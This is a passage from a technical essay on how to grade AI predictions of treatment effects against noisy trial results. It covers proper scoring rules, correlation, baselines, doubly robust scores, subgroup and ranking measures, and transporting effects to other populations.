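If the grader treats the trial result as exact, the system gets its best score by claiming more than twice the uncertainty it has. To remove this incentive, the grader turns the forecast of the true effect into a forecast of the trial estimate by adding the variances, and then applies the log score. If the trial's standard error is 10, a forecast standard deviation of 5 becomes √(5² + 10²) = 11.2. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that a proper score remains proper under this procedure.

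Comparing the unchanged forecast with a bell curve around the trial estimate gives a score that isn't proper, because the forecaster does best by adding the measurement error to its own forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show this in *Properization* for a score of this kind proposed by weather researchers. The score becomes proper if the grader adds the measurement error to every forecast.

Widening also has drawbacks. In the table, the overconfident system scores almost as well as the honest one, because trial error accounts for most of the width of both widened forecasts. The gap would reach two standard errors only after about 760 such trials. The score also depends on the size of the trial. The honest forecast has an expected score of 3.83 when the trial's standard error is 10 but 3.10 when it is 2, so a system graded on large trials can look better than an equally good system graded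 on small ones. For this reason, systems should be compared on the same trials.

Ferro's error-corrected scores are designed to avoid this. For the log score, the grader subtracts s² from the squared miss, a correction given in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018). The corrected score has the same expected value as a score against the true effect, which would be 3.03 for trials of either size. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) used this kind of correction to compare AI and conventional forecasts of record heat, because the researchers could not be certain which of their two sets of weather data was closer to the truth.

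The corrected score can vary widely from trial to trial. For the honest forecast, it is about 0.5 if the trial reports 15 points and 8.5 if it reports 35. Naveau and Bessac reduce this variation by using what is known about the effects of similar treatments. If true effects in a field average 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and a trial with a standard error of 10 reports 28 points, the best estimate of the true effect is only 5.6. Their score grades the forecast against the range of likely true effects around 5.6. This is sensible if the field's typical effects are known, but otherwise a system may be penalized for correctly predicting an unusually effective drug.

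Which score to use depends partly on whether the grader needs to know how good a system is or only which of two is better. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) makes this distinction for proxy metrics, which stand in for an outcome that is harder to measure, and finds that the least biased estimator is not necessarily the best at ranking candidates. In the example above, the widened score needs about 80 trials to show that the honest forecast is better than the cautious one, while Ferro's needs about 195. To show that the honest forecast is better than the overconfident one, the widened score needs about 760 trials and Ferro's about 270.

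The main alternative to the log score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with a step at the observed result. For a normal forecast it is

σ [2φ(z) + z(2Φ(z) − 1) − 1/√π], with z = (x − m)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The grader widens the forecast first, as before. If the trial reports 28 points, the forecast of 15 with a widened standard deviation of 11.2 has a CRPS of 8.0 points. A prediction of exactly 15, with no uncertainty, would score 13, because for a single number the CRPS is the absolute error.

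For large misses, doubling the miss roughly doubles the CRPS but quadruples the log score penalty. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that the CRPS can penalize extreme mispredictions quite lightly. But *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) points out that the log score's sensitivity to outliers can favor models with larger variances, even when those models are worse for most cases. The log score is the better choice if confident errors could harm patients, and the CRPS is better if some of the trial results may contain mistakes.

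The quantile score can grade systems that give percentiles instead of a full distribution, as the AI models in Vivalt's study did. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 per point if the result is above the stated value and 0.1 per point if it is below. If the stated 90th percentile is 29 points, a result of 35 gives a penalty of 5.4 and a result of 20 gives 0.9. Hoga and Dimitriadis proved that predicted percentiles of a true value can't be ranked reliably against a noisy measurement of it, so the grader must ask for percentiles of the trial estimate, as Vivalt did.

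### Correlation

Studies of AI predictions often report the correlation between predicted and observed effects. Correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, but not whether the predictions are the right size. Here are four systems' predictions for three treatments with true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points.

| System | Predictions | Mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
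| Exact | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflated | 2, 4, 6 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Same answer every time | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 | undefined |
| No effect | 0, 0, 0 | 4.67 | undefined |

The inflated system has a perfect correlation but the same squared error as one that predicts no effect. This matters for language models because they often predict effects that are too large. A campaign choosing which of three messages to send could still use the inflated system to pick the best one, while the system that always predicts 2 would be no help. But a doctor weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects needs to know the size of the benefit, and the inflated system would mislead her.

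A grader can detect inflation by fitting a line that predicts the observed effects from the system's predictions. For the inflated system the slope is 0.5, so halving its predictions would make them exact. Sampling error in the trials makes this slope less precise but doesn't bias it. If the grader instead predicts the system's answers from the trial estimates, sampling error flattens the line and makes the inflation look smaller.

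Correlation can also depend on an arbitrary choice. When an experiment compares two messages and neither is a control, the researcher decides which to subtract from the other. Suppose a system predicts 3, 2 and 1 for comparisons whose true effects are 1, 2 and 3, which gives a correlation of −1. If the researcher reverses the third comparison, the predictions become 3, 2 and −1 and the effects become 1, 2 and −3. The correlation is now 0.91, though the reversal changes neither the information in the predictions nor their squared errors.

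Sampling error lowers correlations. The expected correlation with trial estimates is roughly the correlation with the true effects multiplied by √R, where R, the reliability, is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between treatments:

R = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + s²)

If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 and each trial has a standard error of 2, then R is 0.5, and even a system that predicted every true effect exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the trial results. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) calls this limit the noise ceiling and reports one of about 0.9 for predictions of which problems a language model will solve more often after further training.

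To correct for noise, the grader divides the observed correlation by √R. The variance of the trial estimates is about the variance of the true effects plus the average s². If the estimates have a variance of 8 and s² averages 4, about half the variance comes from true effects, so R is 0.5. A system with an observed correlation of 0.5 on these trials then has a corrected correlation of 0.71. A second system with an observed correlation of 0.6 on large trials, where R is 0.9, has a corrected correlation of 0.63, so it is probably weaker than the first. With few trials, the estimate of R is unreliable, and the corrected correlation can exceed 1. The correction doesn't change the order of systems graded on the same trials, because it divides all their correlations by the same number.

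### The limit on predicting significance

The earlier power calculations imply a limit on how accurately anyone can predict significance. If a trial has 80% power, a forecaster who knows the true effect exactly will be right 80% of the time, and no one can do better over many such trials without information about the sampling error.

Researchers often design trials to have 80% power for the effect they hope to find. If the true effect is half as large, power falls to about 29%. A system that correctly predicted the smaller effect would also predict "not significant" and be right about 71% of the time.

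Suppose half the drugs in a test set do nothing and half have trials with 80% power. A forecaster who knew every true effect would correctly predict whether the result was significant for 95% of the useless drugs and 80% of the others, or 87.5% overall. Someone who always answered "not significant" would be right 57.5% of the time. An accuracy of 80% is therefore much better than it sounds, since the expected maximum is 87.5%. A system that stays well above that maximum over hundreds of trials has probably seen some of the results, unless the grader has underestimated the trials' power. On a small test set, it could exceed the maximum by luck. With 20 trials at 80% power, a forecaster who knew every true effect would get at least 18 right (90%) about 21% of the time.

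Asking for the probability of a significant result separates forecasters whom accuracy would rate equally. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the result is significant and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. At 80% power, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while one who says 60% or 100% has an expected score of 0.20.

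### Why grading only significant results rewards exaggeration

Grading AI predictions only on trials that found a significant effect favors estimates that sampling error happened to increase, as stopping a trial early for benefit does. In the earlier example, the true effect is 4 and the standard error is 2, so an estimate must be at least 3.92 to be significantly better than no effect. About half of the trials reach this, and their estimates average about 5.5.

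| Prediction | Expected squared miss, all trials | Expected squared miss, significant trials only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the true effect) | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 5.5 (exaggerated) | 6.3 | 1.5 |

The exaggerated prediction scores worse across all trials but much better on the significant ones. The problem gets worse as power falls. If the true effect were 2 with the same standard error, significant benefits would average about 5.

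Weather and economic forecasters face the same problem when people judge them only on disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated one forecaster with the best possible information and another who always added 2.5 to the best forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the first had an error of 2.12 and the second 1.61, so the forecaster who exaggerated scored better.

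Grading only published trials can have the same effect if journals prefer significant results. The best remedy is to choose the trials before anyone knows their results and to grade all of them, including those with null results. A grader who wants to focus on large effects can safely select trials by the forecast instead of the outcome, as Lerch and colleagues show, for example by grading every trial in which the system predicted a large benefit.

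When only significant results are available, the grader can convert the system's forecast into a forecast of significant estimates by removing the part of the distribution that falls short of significance and rescaling the rest. Brehmer and Gneiting show that a similar adjustment makes a score proper when the score gives some outcomes more weight than others. If a system believed the true effect was exactly 4, its adjusted forecast would have a mean of about 5.5, and it wouldn't lose points if that belief was correct.

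### Baselines and skill

A score means little without something to compare it with. A baseline is a simple prediction that a system must beat to show skill, and the usual measure of skill is

skill = 1 − (system's average score / baseline's average score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. System A, which predicted 5 when the true effect was 4, has an expected squared miss of 5. Predicting no effect has an expected squared miss of 16 + 4 = 20, so A's skill is 75%. Sampling error lowers this figure, and even a perfect prediction would get only 80%. If the grader subtracts s², which is 4 here, from both expected squared misses, A's skill is 1 − 1/16, or about 94%.

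"No effect" is a strong baseline in fields where most treatments do little, but a weak one for a drug that has already worked in several trials. For such a drug, the baseline should be a pooled average of the earlier trials. Suppose one earlier trial found 6 points with a standard error of 2 and another found 3 points with a standard error of 1. Weighting each by 1/s² gives a pooled average of (6 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 1.25 = 3.6 points. Its squared error from the true effect of 4 is 0.16, against 1 for A. So A has a skill of 94% compared with "no effect" but is less accurate than the pooled average.

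The pooled average should include only trials that had reported results when the system made its prediction. If researchers published only their successes, the average will be too high, and the system may seem skilled merely because it predicts smaller effects than the published ones. For the first drug of its kind, there are no earlier trials of similar drugs to pool, so the grader can use the average effect of new drugs for the same disease.

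For predictions of success or failure, the natural baseline is the past success rate. In the set where half the drugs do nothing, 42.5% of trials find a significant result, and a forecaster who always says 42.5% has a Brier score of 0.244. A forecaster who knew every true effect would say 5% for the ineffective drugs and 80% for the rest, and would score 0.104. That is a skill of only about 58%, the most any system could achieve on average without seeing the trial results. The success rate should come from earlier trials of a similar kind, not from the test set, because no one could have known the test set's rate in advance.

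*Statistical realism* uses a more demanding comparison, with conventional statistical models that the researchers fitted separately to each experimental condition. These models learn from people in the experiment, while a system predicting a new trial has no such data. A system could lose to them and still have skill at predicting new trials, but beating them would be strong evidence of that skill.

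A skill score also combines different kinds of error. *Forecast verification using information and noise*, from the European weather forecasting center ECMWF, criticizes standard forecast measures for mixing bias with uncertainty. A system that always predicts 2 points too high has the same mean squared error as one that is 2 points too high half the time and 2 points too low the other half. Subtracting 2 from every answer fixes the first system, but the second has no such simple fix. Graders should therefore also report the average signed error. Sampling error doesn't bias this average, so it needs no correction.

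## Grading predicted differences between people

An AI system might claim that a drug works better in younger patients than in older ones. A trial cannot measure the drug's effect on any one person, but it can test this claim by comparing the average effects in the two age groups. Grading is harder when a prediction depends on age, weight, kidney function and ten other characteristics, because hardly any two participants match on all of them. Statisticians handle this by giving each participant a score that averages out to the true treatment effect among similar people, even though it is wrong for the individual.

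### A score for each participant

Suppose a trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo by flipping a fair coin, and half of the patients are young.

| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without | Subgroup effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 65% | 35% | 0.3 |
| Older half | 55% | 45% | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |

Let Y be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not, and let π be the probability that the trial gives her the drug. Her transformed outcome is Y/π if she got the drug and −Y/(1 − π) if she got the placebo. With a fair coin, a patient who recovers on the drug scores 2, one who recovers on the placebo scores −2, and anyone who stays ill scores 0. Among the younger patients, the average is

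½ × 0.65 × 2 − ½ × 0.35 × 2 = 0.3,

which is their subgroup effect. The same is true for any characteristics x. The mean of the transformed outcome among people with those characteristics is their subgroup effect, τ(x).

This solves a problem that Athey and Imbens (2015) describe in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. The usual test compares a prediction with the actual value in fresh data, but an individual's treatment effect can't be observed. The transformed outcome can stand in for that effect. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects in the Presence of Irregular Assignment Mechanisms* (2018) gives the resulting measure, the average squared difference between the predicted effects and the transformed outcomes. As with trial estimates, the noise adds the same amount to every system's expected score.

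Transformed outcomes are very noisy, though. For example, if 40 patients would all recover with or without the drug, and coin flips happen to assign 25 to the drug and 15 to the placebo, their transformed outcomes average (25 × 2 − 15 × 2) / 40 = 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the drug cured half of them. Comparing the recovery rates in the two arms would give the correct answer, zero.

The doubly robust score removes much of this noise. The grader first guesses each patient's chance of recovery with the drug, m₁, and without it, m₀, from her characteristics. Her score is

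m₁ − m₀ + (Y − m₁)/π if she got the drug, and
m₁ − m₀ − (Y − m₀)/(1 − π) if she got the placebo.

Each patient's score is the guessed effect, corrected by how far the patient's outcome differed from the guessed outcome. In the group of 40, a grader who guessed that everyone would recover would give every patient a score of zero. The scores in the main example, with the correct guesses for each half, are as follows.

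| Patient | Transformed outcome | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Got the drug and recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Got the drug and stayed ill | 0 | −1 |
| Got the placebo and recovered | −2 | −1 |
| Got the placebo and stayed ill | 0 | 1 |

Both columns have the same average in each half, but the doubly robust scores have about half the variance (about 0.95 against 1.95). The guesses don't have to be good. Guessing a 50% chance of recovery for everyone would give the same scores in this example, and guessing 0% for everyone turns the doubly robust score back into the transformed outcome. In a randomized trial, bad guesses add noise but no bias, because the grader knows π. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, require that the guess for a patient not depend on that patient's own outcome. The grader can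 meet this condition by dividing the participants into several parts and making the guesses for each part from the data in the others.

### How many patients the grader needs

One system might predict the correct effects, 0.3 for the younger half of patients and 0.1 for the older half, while another predicts 0.2 for everyone. The second system is right about the average but wrong by 0.1 for every patient, so its expected squared miss is 0.1² = 0.01 higher. With doubly robust scores, the expected squared miss is about 0.95 for the correct system and about 0.96 for the other. On the skill measure, predicting the subgroup effects exactly is only a 1% improvement. Reporting these scores without comparing the two systems would make the correct one look useless.

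How many patients does it take to detect a gap of 0.01? If a younger patient's score is Γ, the uniform prediction's squared miss minus the correct prediction's is

(Γ − 0.2)² − (Γ − 0.3)² = 0.2Γ − 0.05,

and for an older patient it is 0.03 − 0.2Γ. Both average 0.01. The standard deviation across patients is about 0.28 with transformed outcomes and 0.195 with doubly robust scores. The gap equals two standard errors when the number of patients is (2 × 0.28 / 0.01)², or about 3,100, with transformed outcomes, and (2 × 0.195 / 0.01)², or about 1,500, with doubly robust scores.

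| Question | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Does the drug work on average? | about 100 |
| Does its effect differ between the two halves? | about 380 |
| Is the correct prediction better than 0.2 for everyone? (doubly robust scores) | about 1,500 |
| The same question with transformed outcomes | about 3,100 |

The second question, whether the effect differs between the halves, takes four times as many patients as the first because each subgroup effect comes from only half of the trial, and the difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either. The third question, whether the correct system beats the uniform one, takes four times as many again. It requires showing that the difference between the halves is closer to 0.2 than to zero, which means distinguishing 0.2 from 0.1 instead of from zero.

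A trial of 100 patients would be enough to show that the drug works, but the uniform prediction would get the better score about 30% of the time. If the subgroup effects were 0.25 and 0.15 instead, the grader would need about 6,000 patients even with doubly robust scores. Pooling fifteen trials of 100 patients with differences like these would work as well as one trial of 1,500, provided that the grader has each participant's data from every trial.

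### Sorting participants by the prediction

Squared error combines all of a prediction's errors into one number. Other measures separately score how well it predicts who benefits most and how much they benefit.

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, group trial participants by predicted effect and use the trial results to estimate the average effect in each group. If the predictions are good, the group with the largest predicted effects should have the largest measured effect. The method doesn't assume anything about how the predictions were made, so it works as well for a language model's predictions as for a statistical model's.

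This method's weakness is that the groups are small. In a trial of 1,000 patients with recovery rates around 60% in one arm and 40% in the other, each of five groups has 200 patients, and its estimated effect has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true effects rise from 10 points in the lowest group to 30 in the highest, neighboring groups differ by 5 points, and some will probably come out in the wrong order. Using two groups leaves a single, more precise comparison but hides differences within each group. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) gives confidence intervals for each group's average effect that stay valid when effects vary within groups.

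Chernozhukov and colleagues also fit a line that predicts the subgroup effects from the system's predictions. The line's slope reveals inflated predictions here, as it does for average effects. If a system predicts 0.5 for the younger patients and −0.1 for the older ones, the slope is one third, because the predicted difference is 0.6 and the true difference is 0.2.

Suppose a system gets the average effect and the direction of the difference right, but multiplies the difference between the halves by k. Its squared error from the true subgroup effects is (k − 1)² × 0.01, while predicting 0.2 for everyone has a squared error of 0.01. So a system that more than doubles a real difference is less accurate than one that predicts no difference.

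When researchers train a model on the trial itself, they have to test it on participants it has not seen. Chernozhukov and colleagues split the data at random many times and take the median of the resulting P values and confidence intervals, adjusting the significance level to allow for the splitting. Researchers who report only one split might keep trying splits until they find one that supports what they already believe. If a system makes its predictions before the trial starts, the grader can skip the splitting and use every participant.

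### Ranking patients

Sometimes a prediction only has to put people in the right order. If a hospital has enough of a drug for half of its patients, it needs to know which half would benefit most, and the exact size of the benefit matters less.

Yadlowsky and colleagues measure this with a curve. Its height at each fraction u is the average effect among the top-ranked fraction u of participants, minus the average effect in the whole trial. In the example, a system that ranks the younger half first gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 at u = ½. The curve always ends at zero because the top fraction includes everyone at u = 1. A rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of the curve's height, and it is zero if the ranking is unrelated to who benefits.

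The Qini curve, which marketers use to decide who should get advertisements, shows the total gain instead of the average. Treating the younger half of 1,000 patients produces 150 extra recoveries, compared with 100 for a random half. The Qini coefficient is the area between the curves for the system's ranking and a random one. It equals the rank-weighted effect with weight u, and is 0.025 in the example.

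The choice of weights affects how easily the grader detects a good ranking. Giving every fraction the same weight puts most of the emphasis on the people ranked at the very top, while the Qini coefficient emphasizes both ends of the ranking equally. Yadlowsky and colleagues simulated trials of 400 people in which the effect varied across everyone, half of them or only a tenth. The Qini coefficient tended to do better when the treatment worked for most people, and equal weights tended to do better when it worked for a small minority. A grader should choose the weights before seeing the results.

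Like correlation, ranking measures ignore the size of the predictions. A system that predicts effects of 0.5 and 0.3 gets the same Qini coefficient as one that predicts the correct 0.3 and 0.1.

A rank-weighted effect near zero can mean either that the system ranked people badly or that the treatment works about equally well for everyone. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence that treatment effects differed between people in two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, but found clear evidence in a large marketing trial. The blood-pressure result doesn't show that every patient benefits equally, because the rankings they tried may have missed real differences.

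### Calibration and treatment decisions

A system is calibrated if, among all the people for whom it predicts a given effect, say 0.3, the average effect is 0.3. Xu and Yadlowsky define calibration error for treatment effects as the average squared gap between the predicted effect and the true average effect among people who received that prediction.

Predicting 0.2 for everyone has a calibration error of zero because the average effect is 0.2, so calibration doesn't reward predicting differences between people. The full squared error equals the calibration error plus the variation in true subgroup effects among people who received the same prediction. Only that variation penalizes predicting 0.2 for everyone.

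If the grader estimates calibration error by squaring the gap between the predicted and measured effect in each of the five groups of 200, sampling error adds about 0.07² ≈ 0.005 to the estimate, even for a perfectly calibrated system. As with average effects, the grader should subtract this amount.

The value of a treat-or-not rule measures what would happen if doctors acted on the predictions. Suppose the drug has side effects that make it worth taking only if it raises the chance of recovery by more than 0.15. The correct system would recommend treating only the younger patients, and the uniform system would recommend treating everyone. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 per patient, equivalent to 50 recoveries per 1,000 patients after accounting for side effects. Treating only the younger half gives ½ × (0.3 − 0.15) = 0.075, or 75 per 1,000.

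A trial can estimate the average outcome if everyone followed the rule, even if the trial didn't use the rule to assign treatments. By chance, about half of the participants received the treatment the rule would have chosen for them, and their average outcome is the estimate. Comparing two rules this way is noisy because only the patients they would treat differently contribute to the difference between them. With doubly robust scores, the grader would need about 3,200 patients for the gap between 75 and 50 to reach two standard errors.

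The next table gives the scores of five systems in a trial so large that sampling error is negligible.

| System | Prediction for younger, older | Squared error | Slope | Qini coefficient | Calibration error | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 0 | 75 |
| Same for everyone | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.01 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Exaggerated | 0.5, −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 75 |
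| Too high | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 50 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.04 | −1 | −0.025 | 0.04 | −25 |

The last three systems have the same squared error, although only one of them would do harm. The exaggerated system leads to the same decisions as the correct one, but only at some thresholds. If the drug had no side effects, the best rule would be to treat everyone, and the exaggerated system would wrongly withhold the drug from older patients.

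Predicting 0.2 for everyone can be too easy a baseline to beat. In the earlier semaglutide example, the same hazard ratio of 0.80 meant about 0.4 events prevented per 100 people at low risk and 3.7 per 100 at high risk. A system can therefore predict real differences in benefit from just the average hazard ratio and who is at high risk, with no information about how the drug works in different people. Yadlowsky and colleagues note that researchers often have far more data for predicting risk than for predicting benefit, and that ranking patients by risk can work well for preventive treatments. It works less well when the highest-risk patients are too sick to benefit. To test whether a system's predictions reflect anything beyond risk, a grader should compare them with a risk-based ranking.

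### The C-for-benefit

The C-for-benefit, or concordance statistic for benefit, is meant to assess predicted benefit the way doctors assess predicted risk. The grader pairs each patient who got the drug with a patient who got the placebo and had a similar predicted benefit. A pair's "observed benefit" is 1 if only the drug patient recovered, −1 if only the placebo patient recovered, and 0 if both had the same outcome. The grader then compares pairs with different observed benefits, two at a time, and checks whether the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted benefit. The C-for-benefit is the proportion of these comparisons that the system gets right, with ties in predicted benefit counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

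Critics object that the two patients in a pair are different people, so the difference between their outcomes isn't a benefit that anyone received. If 60% recover with the drug and 40% without, and patients are paired at random, 36% of pairs have an observed benefit of 1 and 16% have −1. Random pairing gives these same wrong figures in both the earlier no-harm world, where the drug helps 20% of patients, and the mixed world, where it helps 60%.

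The scores are also hard to interpret. In the main example, the system that predicts both subgroup effects exactly scores only about 0.56. A reader used to statistics for predicted risk, where good models often score 0.7 or 0.8, would think that system nearly worthless.

A more serious problem is that the C-for-benefit can give a wrong ranking a higher score than the correct one. Suppose treatment raises recovery from 0% to 22% in one group of patients and from 40% to 60% in another. The first group benefits more (22 points versus 20). But if the grader draws one matched pair from each group, the pair from the second group has the larger observed benefit 28.1% of the time, and the pair from the first group 26.6%. The correct ranking therefore scores below 0.5, and a system would score higher by reversing it or predicting the same effect for everyone. More data wouldn't help, because these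 are the exact probabilities.

Finally, if the grader matches patients on their predicted benefits, the pairs differ between systems, so the systems' scores don't come from the same test. The doubly robust score avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the predictions being graded and because its average is the subgroup effect.

### Subgroups chosen in advance and subgroups found afterwards

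A trial report often includes a table of effects by characteristics such as age, sex and disease severity. If a drug works equally well in everyone and the researchers test 20 unrelated characteristics for a difference in its effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant. In a trial of 400 patients, where each characteristic splits the patients in half, a difference has to be at least 19 points to be significant, so any false finding will also look large. Like a switched outcome, such a finding would count against an AI system that correctly predicted no difference.

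Athey and Imbens point out that reporting a difference between two groups only when it is large exaggerates it, just as grading only significant results favors exaggerated effects. Their remedy, honest estimation, uses one part of the sample to choose the subgroups and a separate part to estimate the effects. The estimates are less precise because each step has fewer people to work with.

The other remedy is to name the subgroups before the trial. Chernozhukov and colleagues write that medical journals and the FDA require this of medical trials, and that the practice has become somewhat more common in economics. Of 189 randomized trials they reviewed in leading economics journals, 76 reported at least one subgroup analysis. They also argue that analyzing only preregistered subgroups wastes a lot of information, especially now that researchers collect so many facts about participants at the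 start.

This disagreement matters less for grading an AI system than it does for researchers. If the system fixes its predictions before anyone knows the results, its subgroups are chosen in advance, even if the researchers never thought of them. But if it names 20 subgroups that will benefit more than average, one of them may well do so by luck, and the user may remember only that one. To prevent this, the grader should ask for a predicted effect for every participant and score all the predictions together, as one ranking and one set of numbers.

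The characteristics must also be ones the treatment can't have changed. "People who take all their pills" is not a valid subgroup, because side effects may lead some people in the drug arm to skip pills, and the patients left in the two arms would no longer be comparable.

Sometimes the data can't be used to grade predicted differences between people. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of randomized experiments on its headlines, and researchers use them to test whether AI models can predict which headline will attract more clicks. But as *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out, the data contain only the number of impressions and clicks for each headline and nothing about the readers. Researchers can therefore check a prediction that one headline will do better than another overall, but not that it will do better among women.

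### Language models and subgroups

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of average effects correlated strongly with the measured ones, and the researchers also assessed its accuracy across demographic subgroups. This helps show whether a model is accurate only for the majority, but a model can be accurate within each subgroup without predicting how the subgroups differ. Suppose three messages change Democrats' opinions by 1, 4 and 7 points and Republicans' by 3, 4 and 5. If a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 for both parties, its predictions correlate perfectly with the true effects in each party, even though it predicts no difference between them.

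Interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, are a closer test. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. This suggests that predicting when an effect will be larger is harder than predicting that it exists. However, the second factor in a psychology experiment is often another treatment, not a characteristic of the participants. Some of the original interactions may also be wrong, because detecting an interaction takes several times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

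Surveys provide more evidence, though they measure what groups think, not how a treatment changes them. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada by telling them to answer as members of particular groups. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, the equivalent of predicting 0.2 for everyone. The models rarely identified which groups differed most, and they exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others. Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, also found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

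These results don't directly show that language models predict subgroup effects badly. If a model overstates older people's trust in doctors by 10 points both with and without a message, the errors cancel and the predicted effect of the message can still be correct. But a model that exaggerates how older people differ from others may also exaggerate how differently they respond to the message, and a prediction that more than doubles a real difference is less accurate than predicting no difference.

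Some researchers simulate particular people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study which found that digital twins, models that imitate specific individuals, don't yet replicate those individuals' views. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), a GPT model answers survey questions as a simulated respondent, once with information about the economy and once without. The paper treats the difference between the two answers as that respondent's individual treatment effect. It presents the ability to observe the same subject in both conditions as an advantage of simulations over real experiments.

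The difference between the simulation's two model outputs is a prediction about everyone who shares the respondent's demographic characteristics, because the model is given only those characteristics. A randomized survey experiment can be used to grade this prediction as a subgroup effect, with a doubly robust score for each real respondent, but not as the effect on one person.

The experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected in their working paper had 105,165 participants. If every experiment had two equal arms and outcomes as variable as in the recovery example, a test with that many people could distinguish a correct subgroup prediction from a uniform one when the effects in two halves of the population differed by only about 2.5 percentage points. The archive contains 476 treatment effects from 70 experiments, so many of the experiments must have had several arms, which would make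 the smallest detectable difference somewhat larger.

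## Grading a prediction for a different population

Suppose a mayor asks an AI system how much a tutoring program would raise test scores in her city, and it predicts 2 points. The program's only trial, in another city, found a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2. The prediction may be wrong for her city, the program may work better in the other city, or the trial may have overestimated the gain by chance. One trial can't separate these explanations, and even a hundred trials couldn't fully separate them if none took place in her city.

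### The three parts of a miss

Call the prediction p, the true effect in the mayor's city τ_B, and the true effect in the trial's city τ_A. The trial estimate is T = τ_A + e, where e is the sampling error. Then

p − T = (p − τ_B) + (τ_B − τ_A) − e

The first term is the system's error, the middle term is a real difference between the cities, and the last is sampling error. The middle term is zero only if the trial takes place in the city the prediction is about.

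Suppose the program's true effect varies across cities with a standard deviation of 3 points (the between-site spread), and every trial has a standard error of 2 points. If the system predicts the true effect in the mayor's city exactly, its root mean square error against a trial there is 2 points. Against a trial in another randomly chosen city, its mean squared error is 3² + 3² + 2² = 22, because the effects in both cities vary, so its root mean square error is √22, or about 4.7 points.

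| What the system predicts for the mayor's city | Typical miss, trial in her city | Typical miss, trial in another city |
|---|---|---|
| The true effect in her city | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| The true average across all cities | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| The estimate from a trial in a third city | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The system that best predicts the effect in the mayor's city gets the best score when the grader uses a trial there, but when the grader uses trials elsewhere, a system that ignores her city and always predicts the average does best. Sampling error adds the same amount to every system's expected squared miss, but differences between places penalize the system that is better for her city more.

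With these numbers, even a perfect prediction would differ from the trial result by more than 9 points about one time in 20, so a single trial from another city can reveal only very large errors.

The grader can estimate the between-site spread by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the trial estimates, as in the correction for noise in correlations, but this requires many sites and large trials. The evaluation of the Job Training Partnership Act, a US job-training law, covered 16 sites in the 1980s and 1990s, with an average of about 270 people each. According to *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), these samples were too small to rule out that the program had the same effect everywhere.

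### Reweighting a trial to match another population

Part of the difference between places may come from who lives there. In the earlier drug example, the drug raises recovery by 30 points in younger patients and 10 points in older ones, and half of the trial's patients are young, so the average effect is 20 points. If 80% of the patients in the target population are older, the expected effect there is

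0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points

This is called reweighting. A system that predicted 14 points for the target population would be exactly right, even though its prediction would differ from the trial's result by 6 points.

Allcott sets out two assumptions that reweighting requires. External unconfoundedness means that the treatment has the same average effect in the trial and in the target population for people with the same measured characteristics. External overlap means that every kind of person in the target population could also have been in the trial.

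The second assumption is easier to check, and nearly violating it makes the estimate much less precise. If the trial has 400 patients, half of them older, reweighting raises the standard error from about 4.9 points to 5.8. If only 20 of the 400 are older, the standard error rises to about 18 points, which is larger than the effect. If none are older, the trial has no data on the older patients who make up 80% of the target population.

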